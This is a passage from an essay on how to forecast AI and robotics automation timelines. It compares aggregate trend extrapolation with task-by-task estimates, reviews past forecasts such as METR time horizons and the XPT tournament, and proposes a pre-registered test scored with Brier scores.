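MacGregor and Armstrong advise splitting a problem only when people are very unsure of the answer, and suggest judging this by how widely their guesses vary. By that standard, splitting should help estimate how many robots an economy without human workers would need, since the number is huge and Cotra and Lee disagree even on its rough size. It is less clear that splitting helps with dates. Someone who is too optimistic about software is probably too optimistic about robots as well, so the errors may not cancel. These experiments also involved multiplying guesses about existing facts, whereas a milestone that needs both kinds of task depends on the later of two future dates.

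### A trend that fits until it fails

Choosing between the methods by how well they fit the past can fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all work is information-intensive and half is physical. AI has automated 10% of the information work, and that share doubles every period until all of it is automated. Robots have automated 1% of the physical work, and that share grows by 50% every period. The last column shows an exponential trend fitted to the total for the first four periods.

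| Period | Information half automated | Physical half automated | Total automated | Single trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 40% | 2.3% | 21.1% | 21.2% |
| 4 | 80% | 3.4% | 41.7% | 41.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 5.1% | 52.5% | 82% |
| 6 | 100% | 7.6% | 53.8% | Over 100% |

The single trend can also predict a period it wasn't fitted to, which is a harder test than fitting past data. A forecaster who had seen only the first three periods would have predicted 41.4% for the fourth, which is almost exactly right. One period later, the same method predicts 82%, but the actual figure is 52.5%, because AI has finished the information half of the work and robots have barely started on the physical half.

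A more cautious forecaster might use an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%. Fitted to the same four periods, it predicts 61% for the fifth and 78% for the sixth. That is closer, but the curve still misses the plateau because the first four totals show no sign that growth will stall at about 50%.

As Hendry and Hubrich's method suggests, a forecaster could have seen the problem in data on the parts. After the fourth period, the information half can add only 10 percentage points to the total. For the total to reach 82%, robots would have to go from doing 3% of physical work to 63% in a single period. A forecaster can check any aggregate forecast by asking how much of the predicted growth has to come from physical tasks.

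Averaging the two forecasts would still give an impossible result. Cobb's simplest method would set the total at 67% and scale up both parts by 28%, which would have AI doing 128% of all information work. Averaging is useful when both forecasts contain random errors, but here one of them doesn't account for a hard limit.

The example favours the task-by-task method because the robots in it keep improving at the same pace. They finish the physical half in period 13, while the single trend puts full automation in period 6. If AI instead speeds up robotics research after the fourth period, so that the robots' share triples every period, they finish in period 8. The single trend's date is then wrong by two periods and the task-by-task date by five, although the single trend still misses the plateau before full automation. The first four periods are the same in both versions, so how well each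 method fits them can't show which will give the better date.

### Track records so far

Forecasts that have already come true or failed are better evidence, but there are few. In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The longest horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Her median was higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

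In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. Even on the old trend, the horizon would double to 24 hours by about September. She now guessed that it would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

Neither number is easy to grade. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that the model might have been barely better than its predecessor or already well above the top of Cotra's range. METR's tasks at the time also couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they couldn't give a precise horizon for a model near her median. A horizon measured on newer, longer tasks would not be strictly comparable with her forecast, which was about the old ones.

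Cotra also questions what very long horizons mean. Splitting a one-hour debugging job among several people isn't useful, but a team can divide a month-long project into shorter pieces. If AI agents could do the same, those that reliably manage 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any length. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

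Other forecasts in this field have had mixed results:

| Forecast | Kind of task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2019–2025 doubling time, applied to o3's two-hour horizon of April 2025: about 5 hours by February 2026 | Software | About 12 hours |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert: 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | Software | 3.1 hours by early May |
| Ho: over 85% on OSWorld by the end of 2025 | Computer use | 83.5% on a revised version by June 2026 |
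| Lee, six years ago: sidewalk delivery robots would soon be everywhere | Physical | They still aren't |
| Holson, September 2025: 15 household challenges would need real advances | Physical | One company demonstrated ten within four months |

The software forecasts were too low, while the physical ones erred in both directions. This would make sense if software has a steady trend and robotics doesn't, but five cases can't establish that difference. The cases also differ in kind, since Lee was recalling an impression and nobody registered the extension of METR's trend as a forecast in advance.

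Brooks has a more systematic record. He has published dated predictions about self-driving cars and robots since 2018 and reviews them every January. In many of them, he predicts that something will happen no earlier than a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong if the event happens sooner, but he gives no probability to score, and he grades the predictions himself.

For longer-range forecasts, the only record so far is how forecasters have revised them. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasts by researchers, executives and forecasting groups. From 2023 to early 2025, most moved to earlier dates. Later in 2025, several moved to later dates, including those of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast chose an earlier date.

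These revisions don't show who was right. A new date can come from correcting a model, as one of Lifland's did, but the forecasters' dates swung together, which suggests that they were reacting to the same news. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than 15 independent opinions would be. FutureSearch, which sells forecasting software, adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict whether their next revision will be to an earlier or later date, since they should already have made any change they expect.

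### The same people, asked directly and in parts

A 2022 tournament came closer to comparing the two methods. Its 169 participants, including 80 *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions), spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). In a survey afterwards, the superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in one year.

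During the tournament, the superforecasters also forecast some of the inputs to a model that Cotra published in 2020, which estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. With their median forecasts as inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, nine times the chance they gave when asked directly.

The comparison is unfair because the model kept Cotra's estimate of the computing power needed for training, and being able to afford that much doesn't guarantee 15% growth. But a ninefold gap is large enough that forecasters who find one in their own work should look for the cause. They may reject one of the model's assumptions, or may not have considered what their views on chips and spending imply.

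A forecaster can find some errors without waiting for the outcome. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by 2070, but only 3% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of them contradicted themselves.

The tournament also asked when a single AI system would meet criteria like those in Metaculus' two questions, but without the robot requirement. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. At the time, Metaculus' forecasters gave 2040 for their harder question, which requires a robot. By July 2026 they had moved to 2032. The superforecasters' median looks late now, but their 90% interval began in 2035, so they haven't yet been proved wrong.

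### RAND's call for independent checks

For RAND, Sarma and colleagues reviewed surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolated trends. They conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge *calibration*, or whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Metaculus is well calibrated on short, precise questions, but that doesn't guarantee accuracy on something unprecedented. Past forecasters also tended to predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction, although the evidence for this comes from a small dataset.

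Extrapolating a trend can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and a benchmark becomes less informative once companies train their models to do well on it. In Cotra's 2020 model, modest changes to assumptions about the brain's efficiency can move the forecast date by decades. Nobody has systematically replicated that model or a later one by Davidson about how AI might speed up its own development.

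Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the assumptions of influential models, show how much the results depend on those assumptions and compare the models' predictions with events. These outsiders should be independent of the organisations whose future the models predict. The review compares this testing to the scrutiny that climate and economic models receive.

The review also describes it as reassuring that several methods have moved towards earlier dates, and treats the methods as independent. Their agreement is weaker evidence than this implies, because survey respondents, Metaculus forecasters and modellers all see the same new AI systems, and many read each other's forecasts.

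### A fair test

No published record compares the two methods on the same milestone. A comparison would need a milestone that requires both information work and physical work, because forecasters using either method would probably extend the same trend for a purely software milestone. The milestone would also have to be near enough to resolve within a few years. For example, forecasters could predict when AI and robots will find and replace a failed pump in a working factory, without human help, in at least 19 out of 20 attempts. The rules would also have to set a maximum cost and require that the attempts take place in factories where the robots had not trained.

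One team would forecast the date of a milestone from an overall trend, and the other from separate estimates for each task. Both would register their forecasts and methods in advance, so that neither could adjust its method later and claim to have been right. The aggregate team would have to name its measure, the AI models included in its fit and the threshold that counts as reaching the milestone, because METR's data can give dates years apart depending on those choices. The task-by-task team would have to publish its list of tasks and say how closely it expects progress in software and robotics to be linked.

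A scoring rule then turns each forecast into a number. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. For a date, each team can give a probability for the end of every year, and the judges can average the scores. Suppose the teams register these invented forecasts:

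| Milestone reached by the end of | Aggregate forecast | Task-by-task forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 5% |
| 2028 | 50% | 10% |
| 2029 | 70% | 20% |
| 2030 | 85% | 35% |
| 2031 | 90% | 50% |

The scores depend on when the robots succeed:

| First success | Aggregate score | Task-by-task score |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 2030 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| After 2031 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

A success in 2029 would clearly favour the aggregate forecast, and no success by the end of 2031 would clearly favour the task-by-task one. A success in 2030 would leave them nearly tied, because the aggregate forecast would have been too confident early on and the task-by-task forecast too doubtful later.

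One milestone could not settle the question, because the worse forecaster could win by luck. If every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always answers 70% will average a Brier score of 0.21, and one who always answers 50% will score 0.25 (lower is better). The test would need about 80 independent questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to be twice its standard error. It would need more in practice, because AI questions are rarely independent and one strong new model can resolve many of them at once. The teams could collect enough results sooner by also forecasting smaller milestones, such as diagnosing the pump from its sensor data or removing a rusted bolt.

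Separate indicators for each kind of task would help explain the scores. For information-intensive tasks, experienced workers could rate AI's output every year, as in the MIT study. For physical tasks, reviewers could repeat Rivière and Denain's ratings of 14 tasks, and for the build-out they could count the robots doing productive work. Both teams should forecast all of these, because an aggregate forecast could otherwise get the date right by accident, for example if the software was ready earlier than expected and the robots later. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading benchmarks often reach their limit within two years, so the judges would need to keep some harder tasks in reserve.

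Two more forecasts would make the test more useful. A simple baseline, such as one that assumes last year's rate of progress continues, would show whether either team's extra work improved accuracy. A forecast of the total that also uses data on the parts would test Hendry and Hubrich's method on AI.

The teams should also register conditional forecasts. Each could state how likely robots are to replace the pump by 2031 if AI has taken over most robotics research by 2029, and how likely if it hasn't. Someone who shares Cotra's view would give two very different numbers, while someone who shares Lee's would give two similar ones. Only one condition can come true, so the result would test only one of each team's two forecasts. But the yearly ratings of physical tasks would show whether robots began to improve faster once AI was doing most of the research.
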